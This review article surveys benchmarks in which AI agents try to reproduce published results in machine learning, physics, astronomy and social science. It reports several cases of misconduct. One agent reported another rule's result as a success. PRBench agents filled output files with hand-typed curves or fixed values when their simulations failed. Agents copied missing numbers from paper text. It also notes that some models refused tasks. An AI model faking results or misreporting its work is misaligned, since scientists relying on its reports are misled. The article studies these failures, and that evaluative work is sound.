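Of the 73 successful runs, 58 used the authors' main script, compared with 160 of the 299 labelled failures. Part of that difference comes from the Reimplement tier, where there is no such script. In the two tiers with code, 58 of the 60 successes and somewhere between 77% and 89% of the failures used it, so using the script was far from enough for a run to succeed.

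The successful agents also told the auditor about any changes to the released code and showed that these didn't affect the measured result. If they had to rebuild a component, they checked it against a number in the paper before using GPU time on it. Successes and failures differed less in their use of small trial runs, which appeared in 62% of the successes and 49% of the failures.

Some agents found bugs that would have produced silent errors. The paper for TAMI, a method for predicting links in changing networks, sets one parameter to 0.9. The released training script accepts that value but never passes it on, so the model trains with 0.5. Muse Spark 1.2 fixed the script and averaged 98.90 over five runs, against 98.89 in the paper. A paper agent built faithfully from the released code would train with the wrong value without any warning to its users.

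A confirmed reproduction can still leave the paper's claim in doubt. The paper on LayerNorm Scaling, a change to how language models train, reports that the method lowers perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 26.73 to 25.76. In the released code, a mismatch between uppercase and lowercase letters kept the method from switching on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found and fixed the fault and got 24.93, which is within 5% of the target, and the auditor accepted the run. But the agent's model without the method got 25.07, so the improvement was 0.14, compared with the published 0.97.

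The tolerance also accepted results up to 27.05, so a model trained without the method would have passed, whether it scored the agent's 25.07 or the paper's 26.73. If the agent had overlooked the bug and trained without the method, its result would probably still have counted as a match. A stricter test would compare both the final result and the improvement from the method, over several runs with and without it.

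### Runs that miss the target for unknown reasons

In 76 runs, the agent faithfully ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. The agent may have made a mistake too subtle for the auditor to see, or the paper may leave out a setting or report an unusually lucky run. Two correct runs can also differ because training starts from random values, and different chips or software versions can change the result further. The log shows a finished run with clean provenance in all these cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

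For example, MiniMax-M2.7 tried to reproduce SemCoT, a method for shortening a language model's reasoning. The paper reports about 46% accuracy on a set of maths questions, and the agent got 39%. The paper describes 300 test questions, but the authors' file contained 200. With so few questions, chance alone could produce much of the gap. If the method were equally accurate in both tests, and the tests used independent samples of 300 and 200 questions, a gap of 7 points or more would appear about one time in eight.

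Without released code, the cause of even a very large miss can be unclear. Muse Spark 1.2 implemented a training rule from the text of one paper and got 11.80% accuracy in an early test of classifying images into ten categories, barely better than guessing. A standard rule got 83.26%. The paper's formula may contain a misprint, or the agent may have misread it, and there was no code to check. The auditor disqualified the run because the agent reported the standard rule's result as a success.

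Separating these explanations takes more experiments. Suppose an agent runs SharpZO faithfully and gets 74%, below the lower limit of 75.45%. Running it again with several random starting points would show how much the result varies. If the results spread from 73% to 80%, the miss was probably chance. If they all stay near 74%, something systematic is wrong, but the cause could be the agent's settings, the computers or the paper.

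The next step would be for a skilled person to run the experiment on the same computers. If she got 79%, the agent was probably at fault. If she also got 74%, the cause would more likely be the computers or the paper, and a run on the authors' own hardware could help show which. Salunkhe and colleagues did not make this comparison, because of the work involved and because they would have had to confirm the intended procedure with each paper's authors.

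## PaperBenchX and PRBench: reproduction in physics, chemistry and engineering

The machine learning experiments in RECLAIM were already computer programs. In much of physics, chemistry and engineering, programs simulate physical objects such as antennas or molecules, and the agent must first describe the object to the simulator. If the agent gets one of an antenna's lengths wrong, the simulation will usually still finish normally and return accurate numbers for a different antenna.

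One task in *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reproduction across the sciences, requires the agent to model a smartphone with eight antennas in Ansys HFSS, a commercial simulator of radio waves. HFSS divides the model into small cells, solves the equations, then refines the cells and solves again until the answer stops changing. Claude Opus 5 built two models, and both reached that point with more than half a million cells each. But the power the antennas reflected, which shows how well they are tuned, missed the required values at 3.45 GHz. GPT-6 Astra missed them too. It had recorded one critical length as a parameter without using it in the geometry.

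Both agents reproduced some of the paper's other results, such as the isolation between antennas, so their output looked reasonable. When the answer in HFSS stops changing as the mesh is refined, the cells are small enough, but the simulated antenna may still differ from the one in the paper.

### From a paper on gratings to a submission

Another task starts from an optics paper. *Controlling Fano resonances in multilayer dielectric gratings towards optical bistable devices* (Hoang, Ngo and colleagues, 2018) simulates a stack of thin glass layers cut by narrow parallel slots that repeat every 900 nanometres. At certain wavelengths, light stays in the layers for a while before leaking out, which produces a sharp feature in the spectrum called a resonance. The quality factor, Q, measures this sharpness and equals the resonant wavelength divided by the width of the feature.

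The agent has to reproduce the resonances for four slot widths and simulate a stack without slots. The first three columns below are Hoang and colleagues' results for the longer-wavelength resonance. The other two are calculated from Q.

| Slot width (nm) | Resonant wavelength (nm) | Q | Width of the feature (nm) | Light periods until 0.1% of the energy is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1607.7 | 17,647 | 0.09 | 19,400 |
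| 50 | 1581.8 | 6,430 | 0.25 | 7,100 |
| 70 | 1556.0 | 3,926 | 0.40 | 4,300 |
| 150 | 1455.3 | 772 | 1.9 | 850 |

The agent gets the paper, a description of what to deliver, and a computing environment with Meep, the free simulator that Hoang and colleagues used. It has seven hours and eight processor cores.

The agent first has to work out which geometry to simulate. Hoang and colleagues give a "grating width" without stating whether they mean the slot or the glass between slots. A width of 30 nanometres could describe an almost solid stack with thin cuts, or thin strips of glass with 870 nanometres of air between them. Meep would simulate either. The task description specifies the slot. The paper also suggests this reading, because the resonance moves to shorter wavelengths as the width grows, which is what removing glass should do.

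The article doesn't give the grid spacing or the length of the simulation, so the agent then has to choose both. Meep sends in a pulse of light and follows it through time. After n periods of the light wave, the grating still holds a fraction e^(−2πn/Q) of the trapped energy. Suppose the agent tests its script on the widest slot, finds that 1,000 periods are enough, and uses that setting for every slot. The widest slot would have 0.03% of its energy left at the end, but the narrowest would have 70%. A run of 1,000 periods also can't resolve a feature much narrower than a thousandth of the wavelength, or about 1.6 nanometres. The 0.09-nanometre resonance would therefore look much wider than it is, and its Q would come out more than ten times too low.

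Meep's documentation warns that a short run, a coarse grid, or modelling several repeats of the structure at once can produce strange peaks in the spectra of periodic structures. *Lecture 3 Applying FDTD to Photonic Crystal Slab Simulation*, from Flexcompute, which sells simulation software, also stresses running the simulation until the long-lived light has decayed to almost nothing.

An agent that knows the published Q might notice that its own is too low and lengthen the run. It could also adjust settings until the numbers match for the wrong reason. To guard against this, the task requires the agent to estimate each resonance from the shape of the spectrum and separately from the decay of the light, account for all the incoming power, and show that refining the calculation doesn't change the answer. If the agent can't find a resonance, it must report that instead of filling in the paper's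 value.

The submission is a folder of code with one script that runs everything, from building the grating to analysing the spectra, without human input.

### Clean replay and hidden criteria

Wu and colleagues built 93 tasks from 93 papers in 12 research areas, including antennas, photonic devices, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. Agents work in ten software environments and have 4 to 72 hours per task, with a median of 7. For each task, an expert reproduced the result, reran the workflow from a clean start and wrote the grading criteria, and two other experts reviewed the work. There are 3,168 criteria in all. Agents can read the published numbers, but they don't see the criteria, the tolerances or the expert's solution. The team has released 12 tasks and keeps the other 81 private to limit the chance that future models train on them.

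Grading begins with a clean replay. The evaluator deletes every output the agent produced, sets up a fresh copy of the software environment, copies in only the submitted folder and runs its script with the network switched off. Only files that this run produces count as evidence, so results saved from an earlier run, packages installed by hand and figures edited afterwards don't carry over. Replay takes a lot of computing time because the simulation has to run twice. The limit for replay and review is six hours for the grating and 73 hours for one of the HFSS tasks.

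A clean replay shows only that the workflow can reproduce its numbers without outside help. A correct simulation of the wrong antenna would pass, and so would a script that writes fixed numbers into a file. Wu and colleagues therefore also require the simulator's own logs and raw output. They check, for example, that each log belongs to the right version of the device and that the agent hasn't copied one version's output to another.

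Automatic checks cover details such as units and tolerances, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also one of the models under test, judges the criteria that need scientific interpretation. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of open-ended physics research, used the same model as a grader and regraded some runs with Claude Opus 5.5. Almost all the pass-or-fail decisions on GPT-6 Astra stayed the same, but Opus 5.5 was more lenient towards other Claude models. A small bias like this could change the order at the top of the PaperBenchX ranking, where the leading models are one task apart.

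### The score

Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ and gets a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. The weights for a task add up to 1, and the task's score is the weighted sum R = Σ wᵢsᵢ. Wu and colleagues count a task as fully reproduced if R is above 0.9.

They also group the criteria into three stages. Modelling covers the description of the physical system and its settings, execution covers running the simulation properly, and validation covers whether the processed results support the paper's claim. Suppose an agent scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on these stages, and their weights are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Then

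R = 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.315 + 0.280 + 0.060 = 0.655.

Perfect validation would raise this only to 0.895, just short of full reproduction, because of small losses in the earlier stages. However, an agent with perfect modelling and execution would need only a little over 0.67 in validation to pass, so a task can count as fully reproduced even when the agent fails to match some of the paper's results.

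Those weights are illustrative. The published averages suggest that the actual weight on validation is about two-thirds, though it varies between tasks. If the other two stages split the rest equally, the same agent would score 0.42.

### Results by model

Wu and colleagues tested ten models on every task. The two GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex and the others in Claude Code. A turn is one step of the agent's loop.

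| Model | Fully reproduced (of 93) | Mean score | Modelling | Execution | Validation | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 59% | 73% | 69% | 53% | 349 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12 | 58% | 71% | 70% | 51% | 113 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11 | 58% | 72% | 69% | 50% | 112 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 55% | 70% | 71% | 45% | 238 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 53% | 67% | 67% | 48% | 259 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 49% | 62% | 61% | 42% | 186 |
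| Qwen3.8-Max | 5 | 47% | 64% | 61% | 42% | 234 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | 45% | 60% | 58% | 41% | 373 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 41% | 51% | 52% | 37% | 291 |
| HY3 | 2 | 28% | 37% | 41% | 20% | 197 |

Fable 5.1 refused 11 tasks and Fable 5 refused 13. Opus 5 did those tasks instead, so the Fable scores partly reflect Opus 5's work.

The 80 full reproductions came from only 22 tasks, and no model fully reproduced any of the other 71. Average scores were highest in materials science, at 84%, and lowest for radio-frequency filters, at 34%, but the gap is only a rough guide because these areas had four and five tasks respectively. It may partly reflect how much work it takes to describe the object, since a few numbers can specify a simple crystal, while an agent has to build a filter piece by piece.

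These models may be able to complete some of the 71 tasks. Each model's score comes from one attempt at each task, and on FrontierPhysics, Opus 5.5 passed 27% of its runs but passed 45% of the tasks at least once in three tries. Repeated attempts help a scientist less than a tester with an answer key, because the scientist would have to work out which attempt was right. Graders also make mistakes. Physicists read all 168 of GPT-6 Astra's runs on FrontierPhysics and found nine that the graders had wrongly failed, which raised the number of passes from 25 to 34.

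### Why validation scores were lowest

Across the ten models, the average score was 63% for modelling, 62% for execution and 43% for validation. In 304 attempts, the agent scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but only 53 of these were full reproductions.

One reason is that a single mistake loses much more credit on the final results than on the modelling. An agent that gets 19 of 20 settings right earns most of the modelling credit, but if the wrong setting controls an antenna's frequency, every criterion that depends on that frequency can fail.

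*CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that many validation failures begin with such mistakes. It splits materials studies into separate steps. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 77% of the tasks that asked it to prepare a simulation's inputs, and 97% of the analysis tasks when it was given correct output the researchers had computed in advance.

Agents can still struggle to interpret results when the question is broader. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, gave agents finished simulation output and asked whether it supported a claim from the original paper. Success rates were between 36% and 45%, with older models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. One agent in the study matched the published number almost exactly but used the wrong subset of the data, so the match did not support the claim.

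Agents also often fail to catch their own mistakes. You et al. describe "circular self-verification", in which an agent's check relies on the same wrong assumption as its calculation. For example, an agent that misread the grating width could refine the grid, confirm that the answer was stable and account for all the power, and every check would pass even though it had simulated the wrong grating. Comparing the result with the published wavelength would expose the mistake.

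### Why more turns didn't always help

GPT-6 Astra used three times as many turns as the two Fable models and scored about one point higher. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used the most turns and came eighth. The correlation between turns and mean score was −0.14. With only ten models, this is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a moderate positive one, so it doesn't show that longer runs lower scores. Codex and Claude Code may also divide the same work into different numbers of turns.

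Individual tasks suggest why extra turns can be wasted. In a task on an antenna with F-shaped stubs, Fable 5 scored 28.9% in 159 turns and GPT-6 Astra scored 27.4% in 464. Neither reproduced the main result, the antenna's response across frequencies. On the smartphone task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 1,024 turns and scored 15.3%. An agent with the wrong model of the device can keep adjusting settings without getting closer, and stuck agents will take more turns than agents that got it right early.

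The order of the work matters too. Wu and colleagues recommend checking a single case from each type of calculation before running the full set. One photonics task, on a device that passes light into a chip, needs 39 versions of the simulation. Kimi K3 had the best modelling score on it, at 83.6%, but part of its output was "NaN" (not a number). GPT-6 Astra received full marks for execution but 41.9% for validation, because in one of its final simulations the device let through only about 5% of the light in one polarisation. Checking single cases first would have taken little time here. In 200 runs by four models, simulations took between 52% and 63% of the time the agents spent using tools.

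### PRBench: results that nobody computed

A team at Peking University published an earlier test of the same ability, *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng et al., 2026), in March 2026. Agents received 30 physics papers and had to write the code from scratch and reproduce the data behind the figures. The team chose papers that describe their methods in detail and need at most a few hours of computing, and experts reproduced each one first.

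The best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex, scored 34%. The same model scored 28.5% in OpenCode, another coding tool. Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Minimax 2.7 and GLM-5 scored between 18% and 21%. No agent completed a task end to end, which required more than 0.9 on each of four measures: understanding the method, correct code, accurate data and complete files. This rule is stricter than PaperBenchX's, which lets a strong stage make up for a weaker one.

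Data accuracy makes up 60% of the PRBench score, and the best agent scored 21% on it. The agent scored 78% for understanding the method and 92% for completeness, which together supplied 8.5 of its 34 points despite a combined weight of only 10%. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in materials science. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 was almost the only agent to succeed from the paper's text alone. When agents also had the essential code or data, success rates were between 37% and 71%.

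Newer versions of all the models in PRBench have since been released. On the CompMat-Bench tasks, nine newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, passed between 63% and 98% of single research steps when given full instructions. The stronger ones did worse only on long workflows with less guidance, which are closer to PRBench's tasks. PRBench's 34% is therefore out of date as a measure of what agents can do, but the kinds of mistakes it records are still worth knowing.

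Many of the errors are silent. In a task on atomic nuclei, the agent replaced equations in which the particles and their surroundings affect each other with simpler ones in which the surroundings are fixed. The total binding energies and the sizes of the nuclei came out reasonably well, and a physicist who checked only those would have accepted the simulation. But the energies of single particles were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, against a tolerance of 0.5 MeV. In another task, the agent left out a step that reorders the data before a Fourier transform, which shifted a laser pulse by 500 femtoseconds. The output still covered the original time window, where the light intensity was now almost zero.

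In several tasks, Qiu and colleagues saw the agent write a plausible simulation that then crashed or ran too slowly. The agent didn't find the cause, and filled the output files using a simplified formula, fixed values or a curve fitted by hand. The instructions had forbidden this, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents lose track of earlier instructions during long runs.

One such case involved the density matrix renormalisation group, a method for calculating the behaviour of a chain of interacting quantum particles. It builds up the chain, then sweeps back and forth along it, improving the solution each time. The agent's code had a function for the sweeps, but this only repeated the build-up. The scripts that drew the figures did not use the simulation's results and instead plotted exponential curves with decay rates that the agent had typed in. The files had the right names, columns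 and format, but the values in several of the main figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

A clean replay alone would not catch this, because the script would draw the same curves every time. Changing an input, as with the cell type in Paper2Agent's tools, would reveal it, since the curves would stay the same. A simpler test is to delete the simulation's output files and run only the plotting script. If the script still draws the figure, the numbers did not come from those files.

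## One astronomy paper, twelve defensible analyses

The agents in PRBench often missed a published number because they had simplified the physics or left out a step. An agent can also miss the number even if its code works, because the paper allows more than one analysis. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, a team at Zhejiang Lab ran the analysis in one astronomy paper twelve ways and got answers from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (1 kpc is about 3,260 light-years). The published answer was about 2.7 kpc.

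### Old stars near the Galactic centre

Rix, Chandra and colleagues (2022), in *The Poor Old Heart of the Milky Way*, looked for the oldest stars in our inner galaxy. Astronomers call every element heavier than helium a metal. Stars make metals and release them when they die, so later generations generally contain more, according to the Max Planck Institute for Astronomy's account of the work, *Astronomers identify the ancient heart of the Milky Way galaxy* (2022). A star with very few metals is therefore probably old.

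The researchers started with about 2 million bright giant stars in the direction of the Galactic centre, from the catalogue of the European satellite Gaia. They estimated each star's metal content from its spectrum and selected those with less than about 3% of the Sun's. These stars crowd around the centre. To measure how tightly, the researchers modelled them as a round cloud whose density falls away from the centre along a bell curve, and estimated the curve's width, σ, at about 2.7 kpc.

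In a cloud of this shape, only 20% of the stars lie within one σ of the centre, so the width does not mark the cloud's edge. Half lie within about 4.2 kpc. Quanta Magazine's *With AI, Astronomers Dig Up the Stars That Birthed the Milky Way* (2023) describes a sphere with a radius of 9,000 light-years, which is close to one σ, while MPIA gives a region about 30,000 light-years across. Both descriptions are fair, but an agent would be trying to reproduce a different quantity depending on which one it used.

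### The first attempt

The Zhejiang Lab team used several language models and divided the work among five agents, which read the paper, planned the analysis, wrote and ran the code, checked the output and settled disagreements. Every run recovered the main finding that metal-poor stars concentrate towards the centre, but the numbers didn't match, starting with the count of stars. The agents followed the paper's stated method and got nearly 30,000 metal-poor stars.

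Rix and colleagues give about 18,000 in their abstract and about 20,000 in their summary. For a looser limit, about 10% of the Sun's metal content, they give almost 100,000 in one place and about 70,000 in another, so no reproduction could match all four figures.

The Zhejiang Lab team lists possible reasons for the higher count, including an unstated quality cut, duplicate stars and a different version of the data. The agents may also have skipped a cut that the paper does state. Rix and colleagues removed 2% of their 2 million stars, or 40,000, as hot stars that dust had reddened. Hot stars have weak metal lines, so an algorithm could easily mistake them for metal-poor ones. If a quarter of the 40,000 had passed as metal-poor, they would account for the extra 10,000. The Zhejiang Lab team doesn't say whether its agents applied this cut.

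Rix and colleagues posted their metal estimates for 1.5 million stars online, so an agent could narrow this down by counting the metal-poor stars in that table. A count near 18,000 would suggest the agents had selected or measured the stars differently from the authors. A count near 30,000 would suggest the authors had applied a further cut without describing it.

### A correction of 0.02 milliarcseconds

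The agents' value for σ didn't match either, and the main suspected cause was the distances. As Gaia circles the Sun, nearby stars seem to shift slightly against distant ones. The size of this shift is the star's parallax, measured in milliarcseconds (mas), and the distance in kiloparsecs (kpc) is 1 divided by the parallax. A star with a parallax of 0.125 mas is therefore 8 kpc away, roughly the distance to the Galactic centre.

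Gaia's parallaxes are slightly too small on average. Lindegren, Bastian and colleagues (2020), in *Gaia Early Data Release 3*, checked them with quasars, which are so far away that their parallaxes should be practically zero. The median quasar parallax was −0.017 mas. Astronomers compensate by adding a small correction, and Rix and colleagues chose 0.02 mas. For a catalogue parallax ϖ and a correction δ, the corrected distance is 1/(ϖ + δ).

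| Catalogue parallax (mas) | Distance without correction (kpc) | Distance with 0.02 mas added (kpc) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 1.0 | 0.98 | −2% |
| 0.500 | 2.0 | 1.92 | −4% |
| 0.200 | 5.0 | 4.55 | −9% |
| 0.125 | 8.0 | 6.90 | −14% |

The correction hardly matters for nearby stars, but it moves a star at 8 kpc by more than 1 kpc, a large shift when the cloud's width is 2.7 kpc. Without the correction, stars at the Galactic centre would seem to lie about 1.6 kpc behind it. Rix and colleagues fix the middle of their cloud at the Galactic centre, so a fit to uncorrected parallaxes would probably widen the cloud to include the misplaced stars.

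The random error for a typical metal-poor star in the sample is about a fifth of its parallax, or 0.025 mas at this distance, which is larger than the correction. But averaging over thousands of stars largely cancels the random errors without removing a bias that shifts every star the same way.

Rix and colleagues wrote in the paper that for stars at about 8 kpc "it matters that we apply" a correction, gave its value and cited Lindegren and colleagues. The agents read the value and ran the fit, but did not see that the correction affected the fit until the twelve analyses showed the difference. The Zhejiang Lab team treats this connection as knowledge that the paper left implicit, because the description of the fit doesn't repeat the correction as a step. That seems generous to the agents, since the paper gives the value and the reason for it in the same subsection as the fit, a few paragraphs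 earlier.

Rix and colleagues give the size of the parallax correction but not its sign, so a reader has to know, or look up, that Gaia's parallaxes are too small. An agent that subtracted 0.02 mas instead of adding it would put the 8 kpc star at 9.5 kpc, and the run would still finish normally.

The size of the correction is also debatable. Lindegren and colleagues found that the bias varies with a star's brightness, colour and position. They offered tentative formulas for astronomers to use at their own discretion, and one of them released a Python function that calculates the correction for each star, as *Stellar Physics Across the HR Diagram with Gaia* (2025) describes. Wang, Yuan and Huang (2022), in *A spatially dependent correction of Gaia EDR3 parallax zero-point offset*, found an average offset of about −0.028 mas for 0.3 million giant stars. *The Parallax Zero-Point of Gaia Early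 Data Release 3* (2021) reports −0.026 mas for another type of giant. Rix and colleagues also studied giants, so these values may suit their stars better than the quasar value. Adding 0.028 mas would put the 8 kpc star at 6.5 kpc instead of 6.9.

### Three choices, twelve results

The Zhejiang Lab team picked three choices that, in its view, the paper didn't settle. There were three ways to define the sample of stars, two to treat the sky and two to treat the parallaxes, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses. The team says it fixed all twelve before running any of them.

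| Choice | Options | What Rix and colleagues wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Which stars to include | Three definitions of the sample | A limit on metal content, with totals of both 18,000 and 20,000 |
| Which part of the sky to use | All of it, or only the part more than 5° from the plane of the galaxy | They fitted "central regions less affected by dust" |
| Parallax correction | None, or 0.02 mas | They applied 0.02 mas |

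All twelve analyses ran successfully, with results ranging from 20% below the published value to 31% above it. One matched the published value, at about 2.70 kpc, using a particular sample definition, the parallax correction and the whole sky.

Some of the twelve analyses are more defensible than others. The paper rules out the six without the correction. Its wording on dust also seems to favour leaving out the sky near the plane of the galaxy, where most of the dust that blocks Gaia's view lies. Only three of the twelve apply the correction and leave out the plane, and the analysis that reproduced the paper's number isn't one of them. That analysis may therefore differ from the one the authors ran.

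A match was also likely by chance. If twelve results are spread evenly between 2.16 and 3.53 kpc, neighbouring results are about 0.125 kpc apart, so any target in that range is within about 0.06 kpc of one of them. That is about 2% of the published value, and RECLAIM accepts results within 5%. An agent that tried the analyses one at a time and stopped at the first match would report a successful reproduction, and the user could not know that other reasonable choices gave different answers.

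A paper agent can reproduce a published result and still give wrong results on other data. Suppose the agent included a tool that always added 0.02 mas, and it reproduced 2.7 kpc in a test. The tool would still be wrong for Gaia's previous data release, in which the quasars had a median parallax of −0.029 mas. A future release could need a different value. To adjust the tool, the agent needs the reason for the correction, and reproducing 2.7 kpc doesn't test whether it has that.

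### When the number doesn't match

A mismatch is equally weak evidence against the paper. The published value lies well inside the range of the twelve analyses, so an agent that got 2.4 or 3.1 kpc might have made a different choice. RECLAIM's 76 faithful runs outside the tolerance raised the same problem, and running the reasonable alternatives can help with it. If every alternative had given more than 4 kpc, the published value would look much more suspicious.

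Rix and colleagues also gave 2.7 without an error bar, so a tester has no principled way to decide how close to it a result must be. They called their analysis "in many ways preliminary" and wrote that the distribution of the stars still needed proper modelling, including the effects of dust and parallax errors.

How much the range matters depends on the claim. The share of stars within 5 kpc of the centre follows from σ.

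| σ (kpc) | Stars within 5 kpc of the centre |
|---|---|
| 2.16 (lowest analysis) | 85% |
| 2.70 (matching analysis) | 67% |
| 3.53 (highest analysis) | 43% |

Even the widest cloud is concentrated around the centre, since its σ is less than half the Sun's distance from the centre. So the paper's qualitative finding holds in all twelve analyses. But the researchers also say that the parallaxes place most of the stars within 5 kpc of the centre, which would be false if σ were 3.53 kpc.

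They have other evidence for this from the stars' orbits, most of which stay within 5 kpc. *Pristine Inner Galaxy Survey PIGS VIII* reports that about 60% of the very metal-poor stars in a separate survey also stay within 5 kpc. That survey selected its stars and estimated their distances differently, so it is better evidence for the claim than an exact reproduction of 2.7 would be.

The real range of reasonable answers is probably wider than 2.16 to 3.53, because the team varied only three choices. For example, it tested only one size of correction, and Rix and colleagues could have used a differently shaped cloud. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents received a dataset and a hypothesis and chose the rest of the analysis themselves. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), their results varied about as much as those of human teams in similar experiments. The researchers sorted the agents'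 choices using a fixed list, and about a third of 1,120 items didn't fit it. In one example, a choice missing from the list changed the conclusion.

An AI reviewer judged 86% of those reports to be sound, so reviewing reports one at a time would not reveal most of the disagreement. The analyst's expectations can also influence the choices. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers instructed agents to hold opposing beliefs, and the agents often drew opposing conclusions from the same data. A scientist who gets one answer from an agent should ask it to run the main alternatives too, which takes little extra work once the code runs.

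### The audit of thirteen *Nature* papers

The Zhejiang Lab team also audited thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature* and found that eleven left the route to the result unclear. Two different models processed each paper, an adjudicator agent reconciled their records, and a human expert reviewed every remaining item. A paper failed if getting from the public materials to the published number required an agent to make even one choice that the paper didn't determine.

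That is a strict rule. Suppose a paper's main number depends on 20 choices, and the paper has a 91% chance of stating each one, independently of the others. It would then have only about a 15% chance of stating all 20, which matches the share of papers that passed (two of thirteen). The result is therefore compatible with papers that describe their methods quite thoroughly. A paper also fails whether or not the missing choice changes the answer. The team measured the effect of missing choices on the answer only for the paper by Rix and colleagues.

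Some of the listed problems are real obstacles. For one paper, on large-scale structure in the universe, the audit found three different counts of the same simulations (330, 1,000 and 200) and no stated number of angular bins. Other problems may come from the audit itself. One entry lists "1,0243" as unclear, which is almost certainly 1024³ with the superscript lost when software extracted the text. Several entries only record that the two models interpreted a paper differently. The appendix lists problems for all thirteen papers, including the two that passed, and the team warns that the listed problems are not proof of errors.

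Two entries are easy to check. One compares a predicted period of 54.7433 days for the outermost planet in a six-planet system with the 54.76992 days in the paper's table. The two figures don't conflict. Luque, Osborn and colleagues (2023), in *A resonant sextuplet of sub-Neptunes transiting the bright star HD 110067*, calculated the first by assuming that the planet's period is 4/3 of its neighbour's 41.0575 days. The audit itself attributes the difference to neighbouring planets' periods being slightly off such exact ratios, so the entry doesn't point to a gap in the method.

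The other entry looks wrong. It calls the units of a black hole's mass and its galaxy's mass ambiguous, but the preprint of *A dormant overmassive black hole in the early Universe* (Juodžbalis, Maiolino and colleagues, 2024) gives both in solar masses. The audit doesn't list a different problem in the preprint, which puts the mass of the galaxy's stars at about 8 × 10⁸ solar masses in one place and 2 × 10⁹ in another. The published version may have corrected this. If it didn't, the audit missed an inconsistency that could change a calculation.

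A reproduction attempt can still help find gaps in a paper. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), who train agents to replicate papers, also note that replication typically reveals details that the original underspecified. Someone who knows the field still needs to check the agents' lists of gaps, and it would help if the authors responded to them.

### Gaps in the study itself

The evidence that the twelve analyses weren't chosen to fit the published number is weaker than the Zhejiang Lab team suggests. The team says it never used the published 2.7 kpc as a target when designing them, and that no model had access to the number at that stage. But the team had already tried to reproduce the paper and knew by how much it had missed. The team writes that it didn't choose parameters to fit the published number in that first attempt, but later writes that it "stopped trying to tune the result" towards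 it. The models may also have seen the number in training, since it is in the abstract of a well-known 2022 paper.

The September 2026 version of the article also leaves out much of what another team would need to repeat the work. It has placeholders for the model names and versions, the temperature setting, the random seeds, the number and dates of the runs, the address of the code and the record of the software environment. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the agents overlooked the parallax correction once or in every run, or whether a stronger model would have noticed it. Under the audit's own rule, any one of these gaps could be enough for a paper to fail.

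## Social science: rerunning a study and testing it on new data

The agents in the astronomy study wrote their own code, so they had to make choices that the paper left open. Social scientists often publish their code, which includes those choices, and agents have become good at running it. Agents do worse at testing whether a finding holds in data the authors never used, because this requires matching the original measurements to the new ones.

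### Rerunning the authors' code

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on 54 papers from political science, sociology, psychology and communication. For each paper, the agent got the original data and code, a note on which scripts to run, and two to seven questions about the results, such as the value of a coefficient to three decimals. It didn't get the paper or web access. The researchers also removed titles and authors' names from the files to make it harder for an agent to recall the published result.

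The benchmark's creators ran every paper's code by hand three times and kept a result only if it matched the published one each time. They dropped one question because the three runs gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. Ten of the 221 questions they kept concerned missing data, and the right answer to those was "No Data". Because of this filtering, the benchmark measures how well agents rerun studies that people can rerun, not what share of social science is reproducible.

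| Average of three runs | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every answer correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Questions where the agent couldn't get the code to work | 0% | 17.8% |

Codex often stopped at missing packages or at file paths that existed only on the author's computer, while Claude Code fixed all such problems itself. Newer versions of both agents have since come out, so this comparison is probably out of date.

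On the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench, both agents answered every question correctly. But when Alizadeh and colleagues removed the titles and authors' names, the scores fell to 88.9% and 76.5%, so the agents may have answered some questions correctly because they recognised the papers.

Giving the agents the paper raised their overall scores slightly but hurt them on the ten questions without data. Claude Code had answered all of these correctly without the paper, but with it got 11 of 30 attempts wrong. The researchers found that agents tended to take the missing number from the text. When a prompt also asked for the results that "most closely align" with the paper, Claude Code did no worse than with the paper alone, but Codex's accuracy on these questions fell from 90% to 60%. A paper agent normally has access to the article's text, so it could fill a gap in a user's data the same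 way.

The wording of a request can also change the conclusion an agent draws from its own estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. When the prompt told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs reporting such support rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. An agent's audit, such as the disputed audit of work by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, is therefore hard to judge without seeing the instructions.

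### ReplicatorBench

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Human researchers had already tested each claim on new data for SCORE, a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Twenty claims had held up and 19 had not. A claim generally counted as holding up if the new data showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

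The benchmark has 3,128 checkpoints across three stages. In extraction, the agent records 24 facts about the claim and the original study, then searches the web for new data. In generation, it writes an analysis plan and runs it. In interpretation, it compares the results with the original ones and gives a verdict.

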